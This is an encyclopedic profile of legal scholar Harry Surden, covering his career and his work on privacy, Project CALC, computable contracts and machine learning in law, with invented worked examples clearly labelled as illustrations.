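# Harry Surden: from software engineer to law professor at the University of Colorado

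## Software engineering, Stanford Law School and CodeX, 1991–2008

Harry Surden is an American legal scholar who writes about what computers can and cannot do in law. He is a professor at the University of Colorado Law School in Boulder, where he has taught since 2008. Since 2023 he has also been an associate director of CodeX, the Stanford Center for Legal Informatics, a joint center of Stanford's law school and computer science department. Before studying law, he wrote software at the financial data company Bloomberg and the network equipment maker Cisco.

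Surden attended Cornell University from 1991 to 1995. His CV, published by the University of Colorado Law School, lists a B.A. with honors in Government and no degree in computer science. According to the University of Colorado's *Artificial Intelligence and Law*, a 2019 magazine profile, he took courses in computer science and political science at the same time and wondered how far computing might apply to law and policy. The two accounts are compatible, but they leave unclear how much formal training he had in computing. In *49. Harry Surden* (2014), on the alumni blog 95faces, he listed his favorite classes as philosophy of science, philosophy of mind, introductory psychology and an undergraduate course at Cornell's law school on the nature and limits of law, but mentioned no computing course. He said the law course influenced his decision to go to law school and eventually to become a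 law professor.

His next jobs are better evidence of technical skill. Surden worked as a software engineer and senior programmer for Bloomberg in New York from 1995 to 1999, and for Cisco, also in New York, from 2000 to 2001. He has traced his interest in law to this period. In a 2025 CU Boulder interview, *How to Embrace AI*, he recalled that his engineering work kept bringing him into contact with the legal sector, where he noticed that parts of the work were becoming standardized and to some extent automated. He was speaking about 25 years later and named no particular task or system, so the remark explains his interest in law but does not document the changes he noticed.

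Surden graduated from Stanford Law School in 2005 with honors and a distinction for pro bono work, and won the school's Intellectual Property Writing Award. For the next year he clerked for Judge Martin J. Jenkins of the federal district court in San Francisco.

### *Structural Rights in Privacy*

The essay that won the writing award, *Structural Rights in Privacy*, appeared in the *SMU Law Review* two years after graduation. In it, Surden (2007) argued that privacy protection depends less on law than lawyers tend to assume.

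Surden started from the work of Lawrence Lessig, a legal scholar who had described four things that regulate behavior: law, markets, social norms, and the physical and technical makeup of the world. All four make some conduct more costly, as a fine, a high price, a neighbor's disapproval or a fence does. Lessig called the physical and technical barriers "architecture". Surden chose "structure" instead, because a barrier can exist without anyone having designed it. People build fences to keep others out, but some activities are limited only because they are too slow or expensive to carry out widely with the technology of the day. Surden called such barriers latent structural constraints.

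Surden uses court records as an example of how the effort needed to get information can protect privacy. A lawsuit can generate hundreds or thousands of public documents, some containing Social Security numbers or financial details. When these records existed only on paper, a stranger looking for such a number had to visit the records office, ask a clerk for the files and read through thousands of pages. No law prevented this, but the work involved kept people from doing it routinely, which gave the people named in the files some privacy. They lost that privacy when searchable court documents appeared on public websites, even though no legislature had repealed any law.

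Surden described what those people had lost using a definition from Wesley Hohfeld, a legal theorist of the early twentieth century. In Hohfeld's account, a person holds a negative right when other people have a duty to refrain from doing something. Surden reasoned that a barrier that reliably stops people from doing something creates something that works like a right, which he called a constraint-right. On this view, easy searching removed a protection from the people in the court files, just as repealing a privacy statute would have. The comparison also lets people who want a new law after the change present it as the continuation of a protection they already had, which legislators may accept more easily than a wholly new right.

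Surden also explained why this kind of protection tends to fail abruptly. Drivers can break a speed limit if they risk the penalty, and its deterrent effect depends on the size of the fine and the chance of being caught and convicted. A car whose computer limits it to 100 miles per hour prevents them from going any faster. A technical barrier is stronger than a law while it lasts, because it enforces itself, but it depends on a cost that can fall. Surden allowed that the decline may be slow for years, but at some point conduct that was practically impossible becomes easy. His example from 2007 was the unauthorized sequencing of a person's DNA, which was still prevented by its expense, a protection he called fragile.

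He wanted lawmakers to look for such cases in advance by asking what expense or effort a new technology reduces, what unwanted conduct that expense or effort has been holding back, and how else society could restrain the conduct without restricting the technology's useful applications. Surden applied this approach to radio-frequency identification (RFID), which uses tiny tags that transmit an item's identity by radio. Every can of a given soda has the same barcode, but an RFID tag can carry a number unique to one can, so someone might trace a discarded can to its buyer. A legislature could forbid that kind of tracing before the tags became common, or require encryption in every tag.

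The method is better at finding candidates for protection than at judging them. A cheaper technology makes many things possible, and some of them are harmless or good. Surden left policymakers to decide which interests deserve a law, and he left the question open even for the court files. It is also hard to show that society "relied" on a barrier that nobody had noticed. Surden conceded that it is often unclear whether lawmakers deliberately left such barriers to protect an interest or never considered it. If they never considered it, describing a new statute as the continuation of an old right is more an argument for the statute than a finding about the past. The RFID discussion assumes that the tags have already spread everywhere, so it illustrates Surden's questions but cannot show how well they predict.

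### The founding of CodeX

Surden was back at Stanford by the time the essay came out. He had joined CodeX as a resident fellow in 2006, when it was still called the Stanford Center for Computers and the Law. Accounts differ on who founded the center and when.

In its 2019 profile, the University of Colorado wrote that Surden "helped co-found" CodeX in 2006 and was its first research fellow. A press summary on the Stanford Law School website gives 2005 instead, which matches the center's celebration of its twentieth anniversary in April 2025, covered in Stanford University's *CodeX marks two decades of pioneering legal-tech work* (2025).

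Stanford's accounts differ more on who founded CodeX than on when. Stanford Law School's *CodeX at 20* lists the leaders at the launch as Roland Vogl of the law school, as executive director, and the computer scientist Michael Genesereth, as research director. It does not mention Surden. Stanford Law School's longer anniversary report, *FutureLaw Conference Celebrates CodeX’s 20 Years of Legal-Tech Leadership*, calls Vogl a co-founder and mentions Surden only in a photo caption, under his present titles. However, a speaker biography for Stanford's 2024 conference, Stanford Law School's *Harry Surden*, calls him one of the center's "original founders". Another Stanford Law School speaker biography describes Joshua Walker, an intellectual property lawyer, as co-founder and founding executive director, which is hard to reconcile with Vogl's role at the launch in *CodeX at 20*.

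Surden co-authored a CodeX report on a legal framework for consumer publishing on the internet, Vogl, Walker and colleagues (2006), *Stanford Intellectual Property Exchange (SIPX)*. On November 20, 2006, he was one of two speakers at an event introducing CodeX and another Stanford project, according to a notice in Stanford CIS's *Fair Use Project* (2006), a page of the university's Center for Internet and Society. He was scheduled to discuss the center's background and activities on the radio two months later, as the host announced in Levine's *Hearsay Culture Schedule Through Mid-May*.

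So CodeX was active and publishing in 2006, and Surden was one of the people who spoke for it in public. If Stanford's date of 2005 is right, the likely explanation for the two dates is that planning began while he was finishing his degree or working for Judge Jenkins, and he arrived as a fellow in 2006. It is fair to call Surden a member of the founding group, but not *the* founder. His absence from the anniversary article is weak evidence either way, since Walker is missing from it too.

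During the fellowship, Surden worked with colleagues from the engineering school, directed a Computer Science and Law Initiative and belonged to the Intellectual Property Litigation Clearinghouse, according to his Stanford Law School biography. The clearinghouse collected data on American intellectual property lawsuits from 2000 onward and grew into a company, Lex Machina, according to another article on the law school's site. The work closest to Surden's later writing was an attempt to make a computer apply building law.

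### Legal informatics and computational law

Legal informatics is the application of computing to legal information, tasks and rules. It includes search engines for court decisions and databases of lawsuits. Computational law is the part of the field that expresses legal rules in a form a computer can apply. Genesereth (2016) illustrated the distinction in *Computational Law* with familiar products. Westlaw and LexisNexis find legal documents, which a person must then read and interpret, while TurboTax, a tax preparation program, calculates the tax from the user's figures.

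Genesereth's preferred method uses formal logic. A programmer writes down facts, such as that John manages Ken and that both are in office 22, and then adds if-then rules. Suppose a company forbids managers to share an office with their direct subordinates. The first rule is that if two different people are in the same office, they are officemates. The second is that if one person manages another and the two are officemates, that is illegal. The program applies the first rule to the facts and concludes that John and Ken are officemates. It then applies the second rule to that conclusion and the fact that John manages Ken, and finds a violation.

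An ordinary computer program could catch the same violation, but Genesereth (2021) explained in *The Legacy of Hammurabi* that the same rules written in logic can serve several purposes. A program can use them to check an arrangement, work backward to propose one that complies, or explain a result by showing the steps that led to it. With conventional code, a programmer would have to write separate code for each task.

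### Project CALC

Surden led Project CALC, one of the first attempts at CodeX to apply this approach to real law. The project dealt with the design and construction of buildings. Stanford's Center for Integrated Facility Engineering gave Genesereth and Surden a 2006–2007 grant titled "Computer Assisted Legal Compliance in Facility Design".

Building law is a reasonable place to start because it contains many measurable requirements and the usual way of checking them is slow. A new building has to satisfy the local code, federal environmental rules and disability access laws. As Genesereth described the routine, an architect submits plans to the municipality and may wait weeks for an answer. Requirements vary by place and no architect can know them all, so the answer usually includes a list of problems, and the cycle repeats. CALC's aim was to build the check into the computer-aided design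 (CAD) software that architects already used, so that they could avoid such problems before submitting plans.

To illustrate how such a check works, here is an example with an invented rule and building, neither taken from the project. Suppose every door on a public route must have a clear opening of at least 32 inches. The rule can be written as a logical test: if X is a door on a public route and its clear opening is less than 32 inches, then X is a violation. The facts come from the design, because CAD software can store a door as an object with properties attached, whereas a paper plan has only lines for a person to interpret. Suppose the file contains three doors.

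| Door | On a public route? | Clear opening | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 36 inches | Complies |
| B | Yes | 30 inches | Violation |
| C | No | 24 inches | Rule does not apply |

The program tests each door. Door A is on a public route, but its opening is at least 32 inches wide, so it passes. Door B meets every condition for a violation, so the program reports one. It can also show that door B failed because its opening is 30 inches wide and the minimum is 32. Door C is the narrowest, but it opens into a private closet, so the rule does not apply. When the architect widens door B's opening by two inches and runs the check again, the warning goes away.

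The arithmetic is trivial. The legal difficulty is that somebody has to decide which corridors count as a "public route" and enter that decision in the file. Legal theorists call this problem open texture, and Genesereth illustrated it by asking whether a rule against vehicles in a park covers a bicycle, a baby stroller, or a helicopter hovering at ten feet. He proposed letting people make such judgments when they enter the data, or not using the technology for rules that require many of them. That is sensible for door widths, but it means that less of the check is automatic than it first appears. If the architect labels a corridor wrongly, the program will give a wrong answer even though its logic is correct.

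Some rules are hard to translate for other reasons. Genesereth pointed to an earlier effort by the computer scientist Robert Kowalski and colleagues to translate the British Nationality Act into logic. A clause granting citizenship to a person born in the United Kingdom to a parent who was a citizen or settled there was easy to translate. Other provisions were harder because they depended on whether a government minister "is satisfied" of something, a presumption that holds unless someone shows the contrary, or a definition in another subsection. Genesereth thought later extensions of the logic had largely solved these problems.

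Part of CALC was theoretical and dealt with such questions. CodeX said the project aimed, among other things, to study how far existing building law would fit into a computer model and to develop principles for choosing and writing laws that would. Surden also wrote about the representation of law in *Representational complexity in law* (2007), a two-page abstract with Genesereth and Bret Logue for the International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Law, which met at Stanford that June.

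It is less clear how far the software got. The University of Colorado described it in 2019 as a proof of concept that let architects automatically check whether their electronic designs complied with local building codes. Genesereth, who shared the grant, wrote in 2016 that the project was "never completed due to funding limitations". Both statements can be true, because a proof of concept may handle a few rules well and still be far from something an architecture firm could use. Without a count of the rules it covered or results from real designs, CALC is evidence that the idea was worth trying, but not that it worked at any scale.

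Singapore's government had also explored automatic checks of building designs, and in *The Variable Determinacy Thesis* (2011), Surden called the country a pioneer. Genesereth later described Portico, a prototype developed at the firm Symbium to help architects and homeowners comply with planning and building codes. Portico can show why it rejected a design, for example by comparing the building's actual shadow line with the one the rules allow.

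Surden gave a talk on computational law with Genesereth at Stanford in April 2008, the year his fellowship ended and he moved to Colorado. He continued to study which parts of the law are predictable enough for a computer to apply, a question that CALC had raised in practical form. The question recurs in his later work on computable contracts, whose terms a computer can process, and is the subject of the 2011 article. In that article, he thanked Stanford for the fellowship and Genesereth for inspiring the work.

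## Joining Colorado and writing on computable contracts, 2008–2013

Surden joined the faculty of the University of Colorado Law School in 2008. He later told CU Boulder that he was drawn by Silicon Flatirons, the law school's technology policy center, and wanted to work with two of its academics, Phil Weiser and Paul Ohm. He had also heard a lot about Boulder and wanted to live there.

Silicon Flatirons studies how technology and public policy affect each other, and runs events and research projects, according to the University of Colorado Law School (2023). Ohm's interests were close to Surden's. Grimmelmann (2022) recalled in *Programming Languages and Law* that Ohm had proposed a research program in which legal scholars would write software to study law and test their arguments. Surden thanked both men in his first major article at Colorado.

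Much of his teaching has been in ordinary law school subjects. His Colorado CV lists patent law, introductory intellectual property, torts (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence), Computers and Law, and a course on problem solving, judgment and decision-making. The law school's faculty page also lists a course on artificial intelligence and law. He wrote about intellectual property in these years too, in "Efficient Uncertainty in Patent Interpretation" (2011) and "Technological Cost as Law in Intellectual Property" (2013). The second title echoes his earlier privacy essay, which argued that expense can restrain people much as a law does.

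### *The Variable Determinacy Thesis*

In March 2009, Surden gave a talk at Colorado called "Can Computers Come to Legal Conclusions?" He argued in *The Variable Determinacy Thesis*, published two years later, that they can, but only in areas of law where the outcome is fairly predictable.

Surden was trying to reconcile two views, each with evidence behind it. Legal scholars tended to think that legal reasoning involved too much judgment for a computer, and it was hard to imagine a program deciding most free speech disputes. Some computer scientists were more confident in computers' ability to do it, and the Internal Revenue Service routinely accepted TurboTax's calculations.

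Surden's explanation was that determinacy, meaning the constrained predictability of legal outcomes, varies from one "legal context" to another. A legal context is a recurring situation in which people have to work out what the law requires, such as filing an income tax return or driving on a highway. To compare contexts, he looked for points where an official has a choice, because each choice makes the outcome harder to predict. A judge, for example, may be able to choose which law governs a case, how to read that law, or whether to make an exception.

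Surden took these points of choice from the legal realists of the early twentieth century and later critical legal studies scholars, who had described them to show how uncertain law is. He reasoned that the same list could identify where law is fairly certain, because the choices there are few. He credited the idea of sorting the choices systematically to *Getting to Maybe*, a guide to law school exams by Richard Fischl and Jeremy Paul.

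Income tax shows how the model works. A fixed body of statutes, regulations and official interpretations settles most returns. Officials could in theory look beyond these sources and challenge taxpayers who relied on them, but formal rules and habits of restraint usually prevent this. A programmer therefore knows in advance which rules to put into the software.

Speed limits are simpler still. A program can identify likely violations by checking the speeds of passing cars against a 65-mile-per-hour limit. But Surden noted that New York also requires drivers to go no faster than is reasonable and prudent in the conditions, so a driver under the posted limit may still be breaking the law.

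Surden also thought lawmakers could deliberately adjust how determinate a law is through what he called meta-rules, or rules about rules. One example would be a provision that a statute's listed exceptions are the only ones. Such a provision makes the law easier to automate but removes the flexibility that lets an official avoid an unfair result. Surden said that this trade-off would not be desirable in many or most areas, and that he was not recommending automation wherever it was possible.

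The thesis explains why tax software and building checks like those of CALC were plausible while a program for free speech cases was not. It is comparative, so it helps less with borderline areas, where someone still has to decide how much certainty is enough. It also covers only programs that apply rules, and computers can be used in law in other ways. Surden cited a study in which experts correctly predicted 59% of Supreme Court outcomes and a statistical model predicted 75%. The model did well in an area he considered notoriously unpredictable, but predicting how judges will vote is different from determining what the law requires.

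### *Computable Contracts*

Contracts were a natural next step for the argument because the parties write their own rules. Two firms can agree to make their terms clearer, whereas making a statute more determinate requires a legislature. In *Computable Contracts*, Surden (2012) explained how some firms were already writing clearer terms in a form that computers could process.

Checking whether someone has kept a contract means working out what the parties promised and under what conditions, then comparing that with what happened. *Computable contracts (Surden, 2012)*, Inari's reading notes on the article, summarizes why computers were bad at both tasks. Software of the time could not understand ordinary English well enough to work out what a contract required. The comparison was also difficult because lawyers often leave terms vague on purpose, so that the contract can cover events nobody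 foresaw. Applying such terms takes common sense, which the software lacked.

Surden proposed avoiding the language problem by having the parties record their terms as data, either instead of an English document or alongside one. He called this data-oriented contracting. The data might be a record in a database or a program in a computer language. The parties also have to agree on what each entry means, which they can do by adopting a published standard that sets out a common format and how to interpret it.

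To let a program check whether they kept their promises, the parties must record the test for performance as rules, in addition to the promises themselves, and give the program outside data about what happened, such as the state of their bank accounts. The contract is computable when the program can process both the terms and the test. The parties can make only part of an agreement computable and leave the rest in English.

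Sometimes a program cannot check the relevant fact directly and has to use a substitute. A film license, for example, may allow streaming only in the United States. The software cannot directly determine where viewers are, but it can estimate their location from their IP addresses, the numbers that identify their internet connections. Surden suggested that the parties might accept this imperfect test as accurate enough and prefer it to a written clause.

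The immediate benefit is cheaper monitoring, since nobody has to compare each promise with the records by hand. In *Computable Contracts Explained*, a shorter account for a legal blog, Surden (2014) added that other software can use the same data. For example, a bank's risk management system can analyze thousands of computable contracts without anyone reading them first.

### A stock option as a computable contract

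Surden's main example of a contract that firms routinely keep as data was the equity option. The option below is an illustration with invented parties and numbers, not taken from the article. A call option gives its holder the right, but not the duty, to buy shares at a fixed "strike" price until a set date. Suppose Ana Ruiz pays Birch Securities $300 for a call option on shares of Northfield Motors, and the parties store these terms:

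| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Holder | Ana Ruiz |
| Seller of the option | Birch Securities |
| Shares | 100 shares of Northfield Motors |
| Strike price | $50 per share |
| Expiry date | December 20, 2013 |
| Deadline for notice of exercise | 5:00 p.m. New York time on the expiry date |
| Time to settle | 3 business days after notice |

A notice of exercise is the holder's message that she wants to buy. The parties agree on three rules for handling it:

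- If a notice comes from the holder's account by the deadline, and she has not already exercised the option, the notice is valid.
- If the notice is valid, the holder owes the strike price multiplied by the number of shares, and the seller owes the shares. Both must deliver within three business days.
- If either party has not delivered in full by then, that party is in default.

On Wednesday, December 18, Northfield's shares are trading at $58, and Ruiz sends notice at 10:15 a.m. The program checks the sender and the time against the record and accepts the notice. It calculates that she owes 100 × $50 = $5,000 and sets the settlement date at Monday, December 23. Ruiz pays on Thursday. By the end of Monday, Birch has transferred only 60 shares, so the program reports that Birch is in default by 40 shares.

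If Birch had delivered all the shares, Ruiz would have paid $5,000 for shares worth $5,800 at Wednesday's price, a gain of $500 after the cost of the option. The program does not need that figure, because the market price affects whether Ruiz wants to exercise the option but not whether her notice is valid.

Surden described the result of such a check as a *prima facie* assessment, meaning a first finding that stands unless someone shows it is wrong. The program relies only on its records. Birch might prove that an intruder sent the notice from Ruiz's account, or that the share register had missed a transfer. If Ruiz had sent her notice at 5:01 p.m. on December 20, the program would have rejected it, but she might have had evidence that Birch agreed by telephone to extend the deadline. A court could find any of these facts decisive, but the three rules don't account for them. Surden acknowledged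 that corrupted data or wrongly executed contracts could cause trouble, and noted that the parties could agree in advance on a process for handling them.

### Terms that resist the method

Some promises are hard to turn into a test at all. Suppose Northfield hires a distributor that promises to use "reasonable efforts" to sell its cars in Colorado. A program could count the distributor's sales calls and add up its advertising, but no total would show whether its efforts were reasonable. That depends on the state of the market, what more effort would cost, and what other distributors do in the same position.

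The parties could replace the phrase with a minimum of 40 sales calls a month, which a program could easily check, but this would change the bargain. A distributor that made 40 careless calls would comply, while one that won a large order after 30 calls would not. The number of calls is a much worse substitute for effort than an IP address is for a viewer's location.

Surden accepted that most contracts were unsuitable for computable form. He limited his claim to standardized agreements in which both the law and the facts are relatively certain. He had identified much the same conditions for public law a year earlier.

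In *Computable Contracts?*, Ken Adams, a specialist in contract drafting, found computable contracts feasible within Surden's limits but predicted that they would always be irrelevant to the broader world of contracts. He admitted that he had only scanned Surden's article. Adams also gave little weight to how much trade a few kinds of financial contract can cover, which was why Surden considered them worth studying.

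A reader of Adams's blog thought that almost any commercial contract could be partly computable. Another replied that a termination clause taken from one form had badly undermined a licensing clause taken from another, and that the drafter might have missed the conflict if the termination clause had been automated. This is a serious problem for partial automation, because a program may apply one clause correctly while the contract as a whole requires something else.

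### Did Surden originate the concept?

Colorado's faculty page says Surden is known for originating the concept of computable contracts, and a Stanford Law School biography calls him their creator. It is reasonable to credit him with the name and the legal theory, but the practice and much of the technical idea are older.

Surden presented the article as an explanation of what firms were already doing. In 2014, he wrote that many contracts for stocks and derivatives had become computable over the previous ten years. Another of Adams's readers compared the approach to electronic data interchange (EDI), an older system in which companies' computers exchange orders and other business messages in a standard format.

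Computer scientists had also written about contracts in digital form. In 1996 Nick Szabo defined a smart contract as a set of digital promises and the protocols through which the parties carry them out (Chaudhri, 2022, *Computable Contracts in the Financial Services Industry*). Szabo's definition emphasizes performance, whereas Surden was mainly interested in assessing compliance. In the Northfield example, a smart contract would itself transfer the shares to Ruiz, while a computable contract could leave the transfer to Birch's staff and report that 40 shares were missing. The two ideas overlap, since a program that can determine what Birch owes could often be made to deliver it.

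The earlier work closest to the option example is a programming language for financial contracts that Simon Peyton Jones, Jean-Marc Eber and Julian Seward published in 2000. Grimmelmann calls its ten basic operations "both powerful and elegant". Among them, *or* lets a party choose between two obligations, and *anytime* lets a party choose when to take one on. Ruiz's option involves both choices, because she may buy at $50 or do nothing, and she may buy at any time before the option expires.

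Other researchers had worked on contracts that combined legal terms with formal rules. In the late 1990s Ian Grigg proposed the Ricardian contract, a digital document intended for both people and computers to read. In 2004 Benjamin Grosof and Terrence Poon published a method for representing contracts and their exceptions as rules. Surden wrote in 2011 that research in the wider field of automated legal analysis went back to the early 1960s.

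His contribution was to explain to lawyers how data can express a contractual obligation and which agreements suit this treatment. He wrote that legal scholars had largely overlooked such contracts. Cummins and Clack (2020), in *Transforming Commercial Contracts through Computable Contracting*, credit him with the first extensive use and discussion of the term "computable contracting". His CV shows that he had used "Computable Contracts" as a talk title by April 2011. Someone may have used the words in passing before then, but Surden can fairly be credited with establishing the term and developing the legal theory behind it.

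### Toward a common standard

A computable contract is more useful if different firms' software can read it. In September 2017, Surden organized a two-day workshop at Stanford on a Legal Specification Protocol, the organizers' name for a shared standard for writing contracts and other legal rules as executable code. University of Colorado Law School's *Professor Surden Organizes Computable Contracts Workshop* traces the concept to his 2012 article. More than 50 people took part in the workshop, according to The Legal Tech Lab.

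Stanford Law School's agenda for the workshop lists Rebecca Purdom of Emory University as program chair and Oliver Goodenough of Vermont Law School as leader of the session on goals. Surden led the session on the elements the protocol would need.

In *Developing a Legal Specification Protocol* (2019), the LSP Working Group compared legal automation to the early online services CompuServe and AOL, which were separate systems until shared internet protocols allowed a common network to grow. The group explained that it began with contracts because they are usually shorter than statutes and need the agreement of only a few parties.

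In the white paper, the group also identified a gap in existing software, which mostly handled the "happy path", where everyone performs as expected. Much of a lawyer's work on a complex contract concerns what happens when someone doesn't. The Northfield rules, for instance, stop once Birch is in default. A fuller contract might require Ruiz to give notice of the default, give Birch a few days to fix it, and then set damages. A loan contract may also let the lender demand early repayment when the borrower falls behind on taxes, even if every loan payment has arrived on time. By February 2019 the group had summarized the requirements and surveyed existing projects, but it had not yet written the protocol.

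In *Contract as Automaton*, Flood and Goodenough (2015) had already suggested representing these alternative paths by treating a financial contract as a fixed set of states, with rules for moving from one state to another when a specified event occurs. Chaudhri later used a more general version of this approach for an automatic payment agreement on a car loan, which could be active, invoiced, awaiting payment, overdue or terminated.

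Chaudhri extended Surden's idea beyond checking compliance to a program that was also meant to answer customers' questions about the agreement and simulate what would happen if they missed a payment. Translating the agreement into logic exposed a flaw in one clause, which referred to some other due date agreed between the parties without saying where to find it. Another clause allowed the lender to cancel after a failed payment but did not require it, so a person still had to decide. The example shows that translation can improve a contract's wording, but it covers one simple agreement and is not a test in a working bank.

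In 2021, Surden moderated a CodeX (2021) panel on computable contracts that gave particular attention to insurance policies. Genesereth (2021), in *Contract Definition Language*, reported that Allstate and AXA were investigating computable contracts and looking for a suitable language. Their interest suggests a possible market, but it does not show that either company was using such contracts. Genesereth thought the hardest step was often devising an ontology, the list of things and relationships that a contract refers to. For health insurance, that might mean defining what counts as a hospital stay before writing any rule about paying for one.

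Legal scholars also took up the idea. Reyes (2021) noted that several of them had placed smart contracts within a longer history of computable contracting. In *Predictive Contracting*, Williams proposed using computable contracts as one source of data for predicting how particular terms will turn out, so that lawyers can draft better terms.

Surden spent 2022 as a visiting scholar at Stanford, where he returned to computable contracts as his main subject. In 2023 he presented a "Contract Object Model" at Stanford in April and at the International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Law in Portugal in June. The name suggests a parallel with the Document Object Model, a web standard that lets programs find and change individual parts of a page.

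## Machine learning and the values built into legal software, 2014–2022

Project CALC's building checks and computable contracts both depend on people writing the rules in advance. In 2014 Surden turned to machine learning, in which a program derives rules from examples. His article on the subject appeared that March in a *Washington Law Review* symposium issue on artificial intelligence and the law. Over the next eight years, his focus moved from what such programs could do for lawyers to the judgments and interests that designers build into them.

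### *Machine Learning and Law*

Surden (2014), in *Machine Learning and Law*, argued that AI could matter to legal practice before computers could reason like trained attorneys, because a computer can sometimes do by other means a task for which a person needs intelligence. Lawyers reason abstractly and solve problems when both the law and the facts are uncertain, which the software of the time could not do.

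Surden's example in *Machine Learning and Law* was the email spam filter. The program compares messages that a user has flagged as spam with the rest, and looks for features that are more common in the flagged ones. It might find that the phrase "Earn Extra Cash" is a sign of spam and use it to sort new mail, although no programmer wrote a rule about the phrase. As the user flags more messages, the program finds more signs and makes fewer mistakes. Surden called this "learning" largely a metaphor, because the program doesn't learn the way a person does.

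The numbers below are an illustration and do not come from the article. Suppose 40% of all mail is spam, and a certain word appears in 30% of spam and 2% of other mail. Out of 1,000 messages, 400 are spam, and 120 of those contain the word. Of the 600 other messages, 12 contain it. The chance that a message with the word is spam is therefore:

120 / (120 + 12) ≈ 91%

The result depends on new mail resembling the old. In an account where only 5% of mail is spam, 1,000 messages include 50 spam messages, 15 with the word, and 950 others, 19 with the word. The chance that a message with the word is spam is now 15 out of 34, or about 44%, even though the word appears in spam and in other mail at the same rates as before. A filter that still used 91% would throw away more wanted messages than spam.

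Surden concluded from the filter that, in general, patterns in data can act as proxies for judgments that people would reach by thinking. In a talk at CodeX, quoted in *Machine Learning* (2014) on the Canadian legal blog Slaw, he said that such proxies can lead to results close to those of "a similarly situated person". He applied this only to some legal tasks for which an approximate answer is good enough.

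### Uses and limits in legal practice

The clearest use was document review. In a large lawsuit, one side may hand over hundreds of thousands of documents, and lawyers used to read each one to decide whether it was relevant. With machine learning, they can label some as relevant or irrelevant, and a program looks for patterns that separate the two groups, then filters out documents that are very likely irrelevant. Lawyers still read the rest and decide which are relevant and which are privileged, meaning the client may withhold them from the other side.

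Surden also discussed predicting how cases will end. He pointed to a model by Daniel Katz, Michael Bommarito and Josh Blackman that used the justices' past votes to predict Supreme Court decisions. According to Slaw, similar methods might help a lawyer estimate a client's risk of liability, the prospects of a settlement or the likely damages. Surden cited Katz, who expected people and computers together to predict better than people alone.

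In research, a program can group similar documents and reveal connections a reader might miss. A patent lawyer could use such a program to look for "prior art", the earlier inventions and publications that may show an invention is not new.

All these methods work poorly on unusual cases, because past examples offer little guidance. They also repeat the faults of their data. For example, if an employment law firm has always turned away weak claims, its files contain few of them, and a program trained on those files may overestimate a new client's chance of winning with a weak claim. Surden advised automating typical, easy cases and saving lawyers' time for work that needs legal skill.

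In *The benefits and dangers of using machine learning to support making legal predictions*, Zeleznikow (2023) argued that machine learning in law was unlikely ever to rival its use in medicine, where data are more plentiful and cleaner. Surden had partly agreed in 2019, when he wrote that good data were scarce in law outside particular niches. Document review is one of those niches, because the lawyers on a case create the training examples themselves. The shortage is a more serious problem for outcome prediction, since many disputes settle before anyone learns who would have won.

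Surden's standard of "good enough" also depends on somebody being able to measure the errors. According to *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024), a legal application is easier to evaluate when people can identify the correct answer and observe the relevant information. The tasks that would change legal work most tend to be the hardest to evaluate. A lawyer can check a sample of discarded documents in an afternoon, but cannot easily find out whether a 70% chance of winning was the right estimate for one client.

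Companies sold legal software that used machine learning. COHUBICOL, a European research project on computational law, notes that the legal research service Westlaw had used machine learning for more than a decade to find cases, and that the contract analysis system now called Kira launched in 2010. But in 2021, Surden still did not consider machine learning very widespread in law.

### Self-driving cars and the people around them

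In "Technological Opacity, Predictability, and Self-Driving Cars" (2016), Surden and the roboticist Mary-Anne Williams considered self-driving cars, a more dangerous use of machine learning than spam filtering. They argued that people must be able to predict what a machine near them will do.

Before self-driving cars, machines that moved freely, such as ordinary cars, had human drivers, while computer-controlled machines, such as elevators, kept to fixed paths. Both were fairly easy to predict. A self-driving car moves freely under a computer's control. Pedestrians normally anticipate a driver's actions by working out what the driver has noticed and intends to do, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. This ability may mislead them when sensors and a program control the car. Surden and Williams therefore asked how law could encourage designs that make the cars' movements easier to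 predict.

This aim differs from making software explain its decisions. A pedestrian at a crosswalk has about a second to decide whether to cross, so an explanation of the car's code would not help. A standard light showing that the car has detected the pedestrian and will wait would be more helpful, provided every manufacturer used it the same way.

A predictable car can still be unsafe, however, if it always brakes too late. Self-driving cars also may not remain harder to predict than human drivers, because people may learn what to expect if the cars obey traffic rules more consistently. The argument is therefore strongest while the cars are unfamiliar, or when different companies' cars behave differently in the same situation.

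### The 2019 overview and its forecasts

Surden used self-driving cars again in *Artificial Intelligence and Law: An Overview* (2019), an introduction for readers without a technical background. He wanted to describe existing technology and avoid speculating about the distant future. He suggested that policy discussions should look no more than about five years ahead, because most authors, including himself, were not good at predicting technology beyond that.

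The overview divides AI into two main approaches. One is machine learning, which Surden again explained with a spam filter. The other relies on rules that people write by hand, as in tax software and Project CALC. Early research on AI and law mostly used handwritten rules, but the field moved toward machine learning from about 2000.

Many systems combine machine learning with hand-written rules. A self-driving car learns much of its driving from examples, but programmers probably write the rule for stopping at stop signs themselves. A system can also pass hard decisions to a person. If police send traffic onto a sidewalk to get around an accident, a car that cannot handle the situation may call a remote operator, who steers it past the accident. Surden compared this with document review, in which software narrows the search and a lawyer makes the decision.

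Surden described the AI systems of 2019 as "decidedly not intelligent thinking machines in any meaningful sense", and he saw little evidence that human-level general AI would arrive within five to ten years. Existing systems did well at tasks with clear right answers and strong patterns, such as chess and detecting credit card fraud, but badly at tasks that required common sense, persuasion or an understanding of abstract ideas such as "reasonableness".

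Surden expected software to take over more of lawyers' mechanical and repetitive work, such as reviewing contracts in bulk before a merger or producing a template for a lawyer to complete. He thought it was unlikely to automate advocacy, client counseling, problem-solving or strategy, and that it would not usually write a complete merger contract. He based these forecasts on the limits of AI at the time and did not present them as permanent.

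The forecasts are now mainly of historical interest. Surden had doubted, for example, that earlier texts contained a statistical pattern from which a program could produce an original and persuasive essay. Large language models (LLMs) trained on patterns in text later wrote such essays, and Surden revised his assessment of AI. His 2014 principle held up better than his 2019 list of limits. If a program can produce useful results without thinking as a person does, its lack of humanlike thinking is weak evidence about which tasks it will never perform.

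Surden was also interim director of Silicon Flatirons in 2019. The University of Colorado gave him a Provost's award during this period as well.

### *Values Embedded in Legal Artificial Intelligence*

The overview closed with some problems that arise when officials rely on AI: biased data, decisions that nobody can explain, and too much trust in a computer's answer. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Law*, a handbook chapter he first posted the same year, Surden (2019) asked how society could preserve legal values such as treating people equally and giving reasons for decisions as AI spread through the legal system. He discussed these problems most fully three years later.

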